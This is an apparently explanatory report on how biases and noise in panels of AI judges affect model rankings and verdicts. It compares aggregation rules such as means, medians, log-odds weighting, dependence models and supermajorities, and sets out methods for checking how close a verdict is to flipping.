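| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

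Removing two particular votes from Chatbot Arena changes the order of the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. In those votes, one of the two unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order, so the result mainly shows that the gap between the top two was too small to mean much.

First place on MT-bench was much harder to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit its expert judges and carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation may be that its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were further apart, since the researchers also found that rankings with larger score gaps were harder to change.

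### What changes when the judge changes

A judge that favors particular models can change how they rank. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis in advance. Five AI judges from three companies evaluated 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with each pair shown in both orders. The answers came from nine systems, and each pair already had a human vote.

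Han and Kim predicted that rankings would stay similar even if judges disagreed with people on individual answers. They measured similarity with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.67, below their preset threshold of 0.8, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

The second column of the table gives these values as the number of pairs, out of 36, that the judge and the voters ranked in the same order. The other columns cover the 23 pairs of systems on which the voters had a statistically significant preference.

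| Judge | Pairs in the voters' order, of 36 | Pairs with a significant preference, of 23 | Preferences that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 14 | 7 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite therefore reproduced most clear human preferences, but the other judges failed to reproduce many of them. Repeating a comparison with a second judge helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna and Haiku agreed on a significant preference for eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those matched the voters' preferences. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made only one mistake, but it was the same one, so comparing their verdicts did not catch it.

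More verdicts would not have corrected the weaker judges' errors. On the pairs where one system won at least 60% of the vote, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the voters' choice in 22 of 23 cases. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reproduce that choice reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16.

The voters may be wrong. Each pair of answers had one vote from one user, and Opus may give more weight to correctness than casual users do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim had planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons. With only nine systems, random errors could have produced the changes in ranking, but the judges also consistently favored particular companies. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while the Opus and Sonnet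 judges both ranked it fourth.

### Judges that favour their own family

Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is hard to measure, because the judge may prefer that family's answers only because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used a judge from each family, and no judge evaluated its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from each pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total.

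Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own family by comparing the support that the same family's answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers, for example, won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families makes Qwen look very biased and Yi almost unbiased, but that measure mostly tracks the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

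Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is more familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Not every judge has this preference. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Anthropic's systems about ten points less support than voters did, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave them ten points more. An overseer who knows only which company made the judge therefore can't correct for the bias.

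A preference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on some leaderboards. Awuni and colleagues note that neighbouring models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0 typically differed by 1.1 points, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than 6.7. They did not rerun that ranking with different judges, so this only compares sizes. In their own experiment, changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

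Adding judges helps less when their tastes are similar. Arbuzov considers a hypothetical leaderboard of 20 equally good models, where noise and the judges' tastes decide the winner. If every model's true success rate is 50%, the winner's rate appears to be 89% with a single judge. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce that to 66%. Ten whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 74%, and no number of such judges could bring it below 71%.

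Family preference could have a larger effect if the same judges chose the answers for preference training. A 6.7-point advantage would turn an even split into 56.7% support. Under the RLHF formula, with $\beta=0.1$ and equal starting odds, the trained model would give the favoured answer 94% of the time.

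## Which aggregation rules resist a shared bias?

If a bias shifts every judge alike, no way of counting or weighting their votes can remove it, because unbiased judges could cast the same votes on different items. To avoid the bias, an overseer needs other information, such as known answers, or a decision that depends only on how items compare with one another. The choice of rule matters more for noise and faulty judges, and a rule that handles one well may handle the other poorly.

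### What the votes can't reveal

Suppose every judge on a panel scores three answers 8, 7 and 5. The answers may deserve those scores, or they may deserve 7, 7 and 6, with every judge overrating the first for its confident tone and underrating the third for its hesitant one. Both cases produce the same scores, so the overseer cannot tell them apart by any calculation on those scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. They write the score that judge $j$ gives answer $a$ as

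$$r_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is the answer's quality, $b_j$ is the judge's general generosity on that prompt, and $e_j(a)$ is the judge's error on that answer. Now take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the answers. Adding it to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged:

$$[q(a)+h(a)]+b_j+[e_j(a)-h(a)]=r_j(a).$$

The scores therefore fit every choice of $h$ equally well. Identifying the right one requires an outside reference or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

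Disagreement between judges doesn't help detect a shared bias, and can mislead. If each error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$, the average error of $J$ judges has variance $\text{Var}(c)+\text{Var}(u)/J$. Their expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of their scores from the panel's average, is $\frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u)$, which doesn't depend on $c$. Suppose five judges have a shared error of typically 1 point and individual errors of typically 0.2 points. Their scores typically lie within 0.2 points of the panel's average, but that average is off by about 1 point. If the two sizes are swapped, the scores lie about 0.9 points from the average, but the average is off by only about 0.5 points, so the panel that disagrees more is more accurate.

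*CARE* (2026) relies on extra assumptions. It models each score as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a liking for long answers, and gives conditions for separating the two without known answers. This doesn't contradict the proof, which allows for such assumptions. But if length raised every judge's score by the same amount, the scores would not distinguish a long answer from a good one.

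### Information from outside the panel

Arbuzov, who cites Afrin and Shihab's result, describes how to isolate a shared bias using items with known answers. Each judge scores the same items several times. The spread of a judge's repeated scores shows how noisy that judge is, and the gap between their average and the known answer shows how far off the judge is on average. Comparing these gaps across judges shows how much of that error they share.

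The reference answers have to be accurate, because if a stronger model supplies them and gets one wrong, every judge on the panel appears to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that two references with independent errors would solve this problem. In their comparison of two reference models from different families, however, the scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is unclear what either model's scores measured on the open-ended prompts.

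Later results can also expose a bias. If judges are too strict with one group of items, the ones that still pass should turn out better than passing items from other groups. In a simulation by Arbuzov, a selector biased against one group admitted the top 10%. The admitted members of that group had an average 34% chance of success, compared with 18% for the favoured group. This comparison can mislead when the groups differ in average quality, because a gap can then appear without any bias.

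A different kind of judge adds information if it makes different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared leading commercial models with small open-weight ones on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, higher than in the nine-judge panel of older models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small one was only 0.07.

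Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The first three models alone were more accurate, at 93.3%, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel had the highest accuracy, at 71.3%, which was four points above the six leading models, or about 12 of the 300 pairs. Adding a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can help, but its extra errors may outweigh the benefit of its independence.

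### Averages and medians

When judges give scores, the simplest rule is the mean. It reduces independent noise as well as any rule can if the errors follow a bell curve, but one faulty judge can distort it. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, work out by how much. Suppose judge $i$ fails with probability $\alpha_i$ and gives an average score of $\mu_i$ when it does. If the right score is $y$ and the $N$ judges are otherwise unbiased, the mean is off on average by

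$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y).$$

Now suppose only one judge fails, and its average score when it fails is $y+NB/\alpha_i$. The mean is then off by exactly $B$. Since $B$ can be any number, one corrupted judge can bias the mean without limit. Adding judges doesn't prevent this, because a larger faulty score can offset the larger panel.

The proof works only if scores can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 5,000 is easy to spot and discard, so one faulty judge can move the mean of three scores by at most 3.3 points and the mean of nine by at most 1.1.

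The median, or middle score, limits the damage in either case. If three judges give 9, 9 and 0, the mean is 6 but the median is 9. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest, so it resists only as many bad judges as it drops. When judges score several qualities at once, Acharya and colleagues recommend the *geometric median*, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the judges' lists of scores $y_i$:

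$$\hat y=\arg\min_z\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z-y_i\rVert.$$

It tolerates any minority of corrupted judges, which means one in a panel of three.

In tests on three-judge panels, some of the scores were replaced with bad ones. When 30% of the scores became random mixtures of the highest and lowest marks, the geometric median's typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18, compared with 1.45 for the mean. When the bad scores were zeros or mirror images of the right ones, the two rules usually performed about the same. When no scores were replaced, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's.

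The geometric median had its largest advantage over the mean when simulated scores fell far outside the scale in 40% of cases. Its typical error was 9.2, compared with about 4,951 for the mean, a 540-fold improvement. This is the least useful comparison, because an error of 9.2 is still far too large on a scale from 0 to 4. Natural failures were also rarer than the simulated ones. Across 13 models, unreadable answers made up 0.6% of the scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and a program can detect those without a special averaging rule.

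None of these rules removes a shared bias. If every judge adds half a point, the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all rise by half a point. The median also cancels noise less well than the mean, so a large panel using the median needs about 57% more judges to be as precise. In the first section's example, where an answer deserves 6.2 and the pass mark is 6, the median of 100 unbiased scores passes the answer 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the mean. With the shared bias of −0.3, the median passes it 21% of the time, compared with 16% for the mean.

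If a panel has an odd number of judges, replacing a majority vote with a median score and a pass mark doesn't change the result. With a pass mark of 6, for example, the median is 6 or higher exactly when more than half of the judges score the answer 6 or higher.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

If the judges err independently and the overseer knows how accurate each one is, the best rule gives judge $i$, who is right with probability $p_i$, the weight

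$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Each judge's vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the answer with the larger total weight wins. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. On a panel with one of the stronger judges and four of the weaker ones, the stronger judge always decides, because the other four have a combined weight of only 1.62. The panel is then right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under majority vote. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "yes" from that judge counts as evidence for "no".

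Separate weights for "yes" and "no" votes can correct a bias that all the judges share. Suppose three independent judges are all lenient, and each accepts 95% of good answers but also 60% of bad ones. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. One "no" therefore outweighs two "yes" votes. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the best rule is to accept an answer only when all three judges vote "yes", which raises accuracy from 67% under majority vote to 82%.

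The correction depends on the known answers used to measure the 95% and the 60%. If the judges are lenient only about software and the known answers are all about history, the weights won't correct for the bias. The formula also treats two judges with identical errors as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the judges' error rates and the right answers at the same time. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdicts, and calculates how often each judge says "yes" when the guess is "yes" and when it is "no". It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer:

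$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})\propto P(\text{yes})\prod_{j}P(\text{vote}_j\mid\text{yes}).$$

The updated answers give new error rates, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

The method can find a judge who answers carelessly, because that judge's votes don't fit the pattern of the others, but it doesn't work against a shared bias. Suppose two judges approve anything that sounds confident while a third checks the facts. The two will outvote the third whenever an answer is confident but wrong, so the method may rate the third judge as the unreliable one and reduce its weight.

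Dawid and Skene's method assumes that once the right answer is fixed, the judges' errors are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace this assumption with a model that physicists developed for magnets. If $J$ is the list of votes, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the right answer is $y$, then

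$$P(J\mid y)\propto\exp\!\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\right).$$

Here $h_j$ describes how readily judge $j$ says "yes", and $W_{jk}$ how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to say it together. If $W_{jk}$ is the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for these links between judges. If $W_{jk}$ changes with the right answer, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

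The conference poster for the paper describes three judges, two of whom tend to agree when the right answer is "no" and to disagree when it is "yes". Suppose those two both say "yes" on 40% of the items where "no" is right, but on only 15% of those where "yes" is right. The third judge votes independently of them and is right 60% of the time. If the first two say "yes" and the third says "no", the majority vote is "yes". But this combination of votes has a probability of 0.24 when "no" is right and 0.06 when "yes" is right, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, "no" is right 80% of the time.

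Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring such links can cause errors that adding judges will not remove. In their example, each judge is better than chance. When "no" is right, the votes lean modestly towards "no". When "yes" is right, the judges influence one another so strongly that almost all of a large panel votes the same way, usually "yes" but sometimes "no". A rule that assumes independence treats a strong lean towards "no" as overwhelming evidence for "no". If "yes" is right for half of the items and the panel leans the wrong way on a fifth of those, the rule stays wrong on 10% of all items as the panel grows.

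A rule based on the pattern would return "yes" whenever the votes lean strongly in either direction, and its errors would vanish as the panel grows. This works only because a strong lean towards "no" never occurs when "no" is right. If it did, the votes would look the same whichever answer was right, and this rule would fail too.

### How much do the more complex rules gain?

Experiments give conflicting results on which aggregation rules resist a shared bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared majority vote with Dawid and Skene's method and with a vote that used weights based on each judge's accuracy on other items with known answers.

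| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy weights | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The largest gain, 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, closed about 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. Accuracy weights could hardly have made a difference on MNLI, because all nine judges were right 64% to 72% of the time and so had similar weights.

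Models of dependence have produced larger gains. The poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues reports these accuracies for three tasks:

| Task | Vote that assumes independence | Same links for both answers | Links that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

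These gains of 6 to 10 points, made without known answers, are hard to compare with the 11% because neither study tested the other's methods or data. The poster also doesn't compare the models with the best single judge, which beat the nine-judge majority by 6.5 points on SNLI, so part of the gain may come from giving the best judges more influence.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* argues that no weighting can get a third vote's worth of information from a panel with 2.2 effective votes. That is a reasonable expectation for weighted votes, but it doesn't limit every rule. In the three-judge example, the agreement between two judges was itself evidence, which the effective number of votes doesn't measure. Whether the pattern of agreement is informative depends on the task and the judges.

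Afrin and Shihab's results lean pessimistic. They used five judges to pick the best of 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. A plain average picked a correct attempt for 10.0% of the problems, *CARE* for 9.2%, and the best alternatives for 10.8%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test could have missed a modest improvement because only 3% of the attempts were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct attempt to pick.

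Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing the rule by testing it on a small set of trusted answers. In their experiments, the best rule depended on whether most judges shared a mistake or only a small group did. In the first case, they rank verdicts by a score that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors. If $m$ judges support a verdict and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the score is

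$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m+m(m-1)\rho}}.$$

A verdict with eight supporters whose correlation is 0.5 scores 1.3, while one with five independent supporters scores 2.2, so the verdict with fewer supporters ranks higher. When a small group has its own blind spot, a different rule counts only the supporters outside that group. The overseer keeps the highest-ranked verdicts unchanged and discards the rest. On eight new datasets on factual accuracy, the method for choosing between rules selected plain majority vote every time.

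### Surprisingly popular answers

Asking a second question can expose some shared mistakes. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and how they expect others to answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say "yes". The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this expect many others to get it wrong. If people predict on average that 75% will say "yes", then "no" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly picks "no". A majority vote would wrongly pick "yes", however many people took part.

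The rule works here because some judges know both the truth and the common mistake. If a bias affects every judge and none of them is aware of it, their predictions of each other's answers won't show it. Language models might also predict other models' answers badly, or predict that others will agree with them.

In 2025, Balasubramanian and colleagues described two successors for language models. *Optimal Weight* weights models by their accuracy. *Inverse Surprising Popularity* replaces the original rule's predictions with statistics on how often one model gives an answer when another gives it. Both improved on majority vote in theory and in tests. However, the main proofs assume that these statistics are accurate and that the models' errors are independent given the right answer. Estimating the statistics can take a lot of data, and they may stop being accurate when the items change. The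 independence assumption also excludes the kind of shared blind spot that the original rule was good at exposing.

### Choosing one judge at random

An overseer can avoid magnifying a shared bias by picking one judge at random for each item and using that judge's vote. The curve's slope is then 1, the same as with a single fixed judge.

However, the rule doesn't magnify competence either. The 1,001 judges in the first section's example would be right only 52% of the time instead of 90%. Noise in individual judgments doesn't cancel out, and one bad judge among nine decides a ninth of the items. An overseer who wants a compromise can draw three of the nine judges at random and take their majority vote, which has a slope of at most 1.5.

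For questions without a single right answer, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to training on people's preferences. It fits several reward functions, each producing its own trained model, so that the share of functions preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If 55% of people prefer an answer, about 55% of the functions do too, and a ten-point bias against the answer lowers that share to about 45%. Under the standard training formula, with a penalty of 0.1, the same bias reduced the answer's share of the model's replies from 88% to 12%.

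When a group has a budget to spend on several projects, the *method of equal shares* has a similar effect. It divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project is funded only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 voters have one unit each and every project costs ten units. If 52 voters want only parks and 48 want only libraries, the first group can afford five parks and the second four libraries. Funding the projects with the most votes would instead buy ten parks. If a bias moves three voters from parks to libraries, the result under equal shares changes to four parks and five libraries, while funding the projects with the most votes would buy ten libraries.

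### Supermajorities and vetoes

Requiring more than half of the votes makes it harder for both good and bad answers to pass. In the table, nine independent judges each approve a good answer with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A shared bias raises or lowers both probabilities by 0.1.

| "Yes" votes required | Share accepted with no bias | With lenient judges | With strict judges |
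|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% of good, 10% of bad | 99.9% of good, 27% of bad | 90% of good, 2% of bad |
| 7 of 9 | 74% of good, 0.4% of bad | 95% of good, 2.5% of bad | 46% of good, 0.03% of bad |
| 9 of 9 | 13% of good, almost no bad | 39% of good, 0.03% of bad | 4% of good, almost no bad |

With lenient judges, requiring seven votes reduces the share of bad answers accepted from 27% to 2.5%. With strict judges, the same requirement rejects more than half of the good answers. So a higher threshold is a good defence only if the overseer knows which way the judges lean and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For example, the models that checked computer tasks in *OSReward* wrongly accepted three times as often as they wrongly rejected, which would justify a higher threshold for those tasks.

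Requiring all nine votes gives every judge a veto. A judge that approves everything then does little harm, because the other eight can still reject a bad answer, but a judge that rejects everything blocks every good answer. If only seven votes are required, a good answer can pass despite two judges that reject everything, provided the other seven approve it.

Whether judges share a bias can matter more than the rule that combines their judgments. Arbuzov simulated employers who each used three interviewers with biases for or against one group of applicants. The interviewers either averaged their scores or each had a veto. Arbuzov measured how much the group's share of hires varied between employers, relative to its share of applicants. As the three interviewers' biases went from unrelated to identical, this variation rose from 32% to 50% with averaging and from 31% to 48% with vetoes. Hires'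 chance of success was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher with averaging. With vetoes, the process could stop at the first "no", which reduced the average number of interviews from three to 1.45.

### Ranking items

Ranking removes a uniform shift, as the ICLR example showed, whereas with a fixed cut-off the same shift changes how many answers pass.

Arbuzov compared the two approaches in a simulation with ten places and 100 candidates, whose average quality changed without the selector's knowledge. Taking the top ten always captured 96% of the quality that a selector with perfect knowledge would have achieved. A cut-off chosen in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places empty when the candidates were weaker.

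The simulation changed the candidates' real quality, not the judges' bias. Either change shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the difference matters when deciding whether to select a fixed number of candidates. If the judges have become stricter, selecting ten anyway is right, but if the candidates have become worse, selecting fewer may be better. A developer can safely use a ranking to pick the best of several acceptable answers for training, but not to establish that a model is safe enough to release, because all the models ranked could be dangerous.

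Ranking does not remove a shared bias towards particular items. If all the judges like long answers, long answers rank higher. Comparing two answers in both orders cancels a judge's preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for the longer one.

Searching through more answers makes such a bias worse. Suppose a developer generates $K$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that, if extreme errors are rare enough, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

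$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $\bar b$ is the judges' average generosity on that prompt and $v$ limits how widely their average error varies between answers. The generosity is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The second term more than doubles as $K$ goes from 2 to 32. As with any average, more judges reduce only the part of $v$ that comes from individual errors.

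### The rules compared

The rules below that can correct a shared bias all use information beyond the vote count, such as known answers, predictions, patterns of agreement or comparisons between items. An overseer can also combine rules, for example by taking each item's median score and then ranking the items.

| Rule | Independent noise | One or a few bad judges | A bias that all judges share |
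|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Cancels very well | Can distort the result, especially in a small panel | Remains in full |
| Median or geometric median | Cancels, but less efficiently | Little effect while they are a minority | Remains in full |
| Trimmed mean | Cancels well | Little effect if the rule drops enough scores | Remains in full |
| Majority vote | Cancels well in large panels | Change the verdict only on close items | Grows near the threshold |
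| Log-odds weights from known answers | Cancels very well if judges err independently | Get low or negative weights | Correctable if the known answers show the same bias |
| Dawid–Skene | Cancels well | Get low weights if they depart from the consensus | Passes for the truth |
| Models of dependence | Cancels well, given enough items | Get weights that allow for shared errors | Correctable only if the pattern of votes reveals it |
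| Surprisingly popular answer | Cancels in large panels | Can distort both votes and predictions | Correctable if enough judges foresee the mistake |
| One judge at random | Doesn't cancel | Decide their share of the items | Remains, without growing |
| Supermajority | Cancels well away from its threshold | A few have limited effect | Does less harm in one direction and more in the other |
| Veto for every judge | Causes many wrong rejections | One strict judge can block everything | Leniency does little harm, strictness a great deal |
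| Ranking by mean score and taking a fixed number | Cancels as in the mean | Matter only if they favour some items over others | A uniform shift disappears, but favouritism remains |

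## How can an overseer tell whether a verdict is close to flipping?

An overseer can compare an item's margin with the largest bias the panel could plausibly have. If the margin is smaller, the bias alone may have decided the verdict. The procedure below combines election methods with tests that researchers have run on AI judges. Nobody appears to have published the whole procedure, so the example uses an invented panel.

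A developer wants to know whether a new model answers better than an old one. Seven AI judges compare the two models' answers to 500 questions. Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders and each time gives a probability that the new answer is better. A question's support is the average of these 14 probabilities, and the verdict is "yes" if support is at least 0.5. The panel returns 290 "yes" verdicts, or 58%.

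The new answer is much longer than the old one in 200 of the pairs and similar in length in the other 300. Experts have settled the right verdict for 100 pairs, 40 from the first group and 60 from the second. In each group, the new answer is better in half of the pairs they settled.

### Measuring bias by direction

The panel gets 88 of the 100 known items right. The table splits the panel's 12 errors into wrong acceptances ("yes" when the old answer is better) and wrong rejections ("no" when the new answer is better). The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

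| Known items | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 3 of 30 (2–27%) | 3 of 30 (2–27%) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |
| New answer much longer | 5 of 20 (9–49%) | 1 of 20 (0–25%) | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) |

The panel seems to favour long answers, but the intervals around its error rates overlap too widely to establish this. Even if the panel made no errors on 20 items, its true error rate could be as high as 17%. The developer would need about 50 items of each kind to reliably tell an error rate of 25% from one of 5%.

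Average support is a more sensitive measure because it uses the size of every margin. Half of the known items deserve a "yes", so a panel with no lean should average about 0.50, provided that good answers are as easy to recognise as bad ones. If support has a standard deviation of 15 points among good answers and among bad ones, an overseer can estimate the lean to within about five points from 40 items. The overseer would usually detect a lean of seven points but would usually miss one of two or three. Estimating the lean to within one point would take about 860 items.

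The seven judges' 700 verdicts on known items count as fewer than 700 independent observations, because the judges share errors. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, an analysis that ignored shared errors found one system significantly better, but an analysis that allowed for them found no significant difference.

The two error rates can also correct the total. If the new answer is really better in a share $\theta$ of items, and the panel's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are $a$ and $r$, its share of "yes" verdicts $y$ is $\theta(1-r)+(1-\theta)a$, so

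$$\theta=\frac{y-a}{1-a-r}.$$

The panel preferred 130 of the 200 long answers, or 65%. With $a=0.25$ and $r=0.05$, the corrected share is 57%. But if $a$ could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.49, the corrected share could range from 65% down to 35%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that most evaluations give a single figure with no interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in a near tie, even a modest leftover bias can make the wrong model look better. It also advises against assuming that error rates measured on one model's answers hold for another's.

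### Counting the items near the threshold

If each judge cast a single yes-or-no vote, support would move in steps of 14 points, which is too coarse to show a three-point margin, so the invented judges give probabilities instead. A developer whose judges can only vote could ask each of them many times.

The probabilities help only if a judge's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this on JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each option and no text. It was right on 55% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% when its confidence was 1. Other judges' confidence is a less reliable sign of their errors. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that even GPT-4 was overconfident about whether people would agree with it. Having the model imitate five different annotators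 and averaging the results halved the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

A histogram of the invented panel's support shows 41 items less than five points above the threshold and 37 less than five points below it. Together they make up 16% of all items.

### Applying a swing

The developer can now apply what election researchers call a uniform swing, subtracting the same number of points from every item's support and recounting. The table compares the result with one in which the swing varies by item.

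| Average swing against the new model | Verdicts changed, equal swing | "Yes" verdicts, equal swing | Verdicts changed, unequal swings | "Yes" verdicts, unequal swings (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9 | 281 | 26 | 274–290 |
| 3 points | 24 | 266 | 32 | 258–274 |
| 5 points | 41 | 249 | 43 | 242–258 |

Swings of one, three and five points in the other direction change 7, 23 and 37 verdicts. A five-point bias towards the new model would be enough to explain its whole lead.

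A strict uniform swing of three points always flips an item with support of 0.529 and never flips one with 0.531. Gelman and King called the assumption of uniform swing "overly strict" and added a random term to each district. The unequal columns add such a term to each item, with a standard deviation of four points. The calculation assumes about eight items per point of support around the threshold.

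The random terms hardly change the expected number of "yes" verdicts, because they mostly cancel. They do increase the number of verdicts that change, especially for small swings. With no average swing, about 26 verdicts would still change, 13 in each direction. The simulation also gives a range, which a strict uniform swing can't. With a five-point swing, the strict version puts the new model just behind, at 249 of 500, but the simulated range is 242 to 258, so either model could be ahead.

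The size of the random term should come from data. Gelman and King compared pairs of elections and measured how far districts strayed from the statewide swing. They separated ordinary randomness from lasting change, which grows with the years between elections. A developer can rerun the panel with reworded instructions and measure how far each item's shift departs from the average shift. If these departures have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the random term in one run has a standard deviation of $5.7/\sqrt2$, or about four points, because both runs contribute to the difference.

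Margins of error also help an overseer judge whether a change to the system had a real effect. Gelman and King used them to show that Ohio's 1971 redistricting, which the Democrats controlled, changed the state's partisan bias by far more than chance would. Wisconsin's bipartisan redistricting changed its system no more than an ordinary election did. A developer who replaces a judge with a newer version could likewise compare the resulting change with ordinary variation.

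The known items suggest a lean only where the new answer is much longer, so the developer should also apply the swing to those 200 items alone. Subtracting five points from each changes 22 verdicts and leaves the new model ahead with 268. Subtracting ten points, the top of the interval, changes 42 verdicts and leaves it just behind with 248.

### Swapping what should not matter

To adapt the partisan symmetry test to a panel that compares answers, an overseer can swap something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first, and see whether the verdict changes.

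In an audit from July 2026, Yang and colleagues reversed the order of answers on LLMBar. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts. The MiniMax models, the strongest family in the main comparison, changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, but all eight changed some.

Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway, since a judge can answer the same question differently on a second try. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff published a way to separate this variation from the effect of the alteration in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They send each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. They measure the bias as the "excess", which is the share of verdicts that change after the alteration minus the share that change when the original prompt is repeated.

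Subtracting the rate of changes on repeated, identical prompts can make a large difference. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and about 9% when the prompt stayed the same, so its excess was only 6 per 100. Clef Flash, which like JEV returns only probabilities, changed 19% after the swap and almost none on repetition, so nearly all of its changes came from the answer order.

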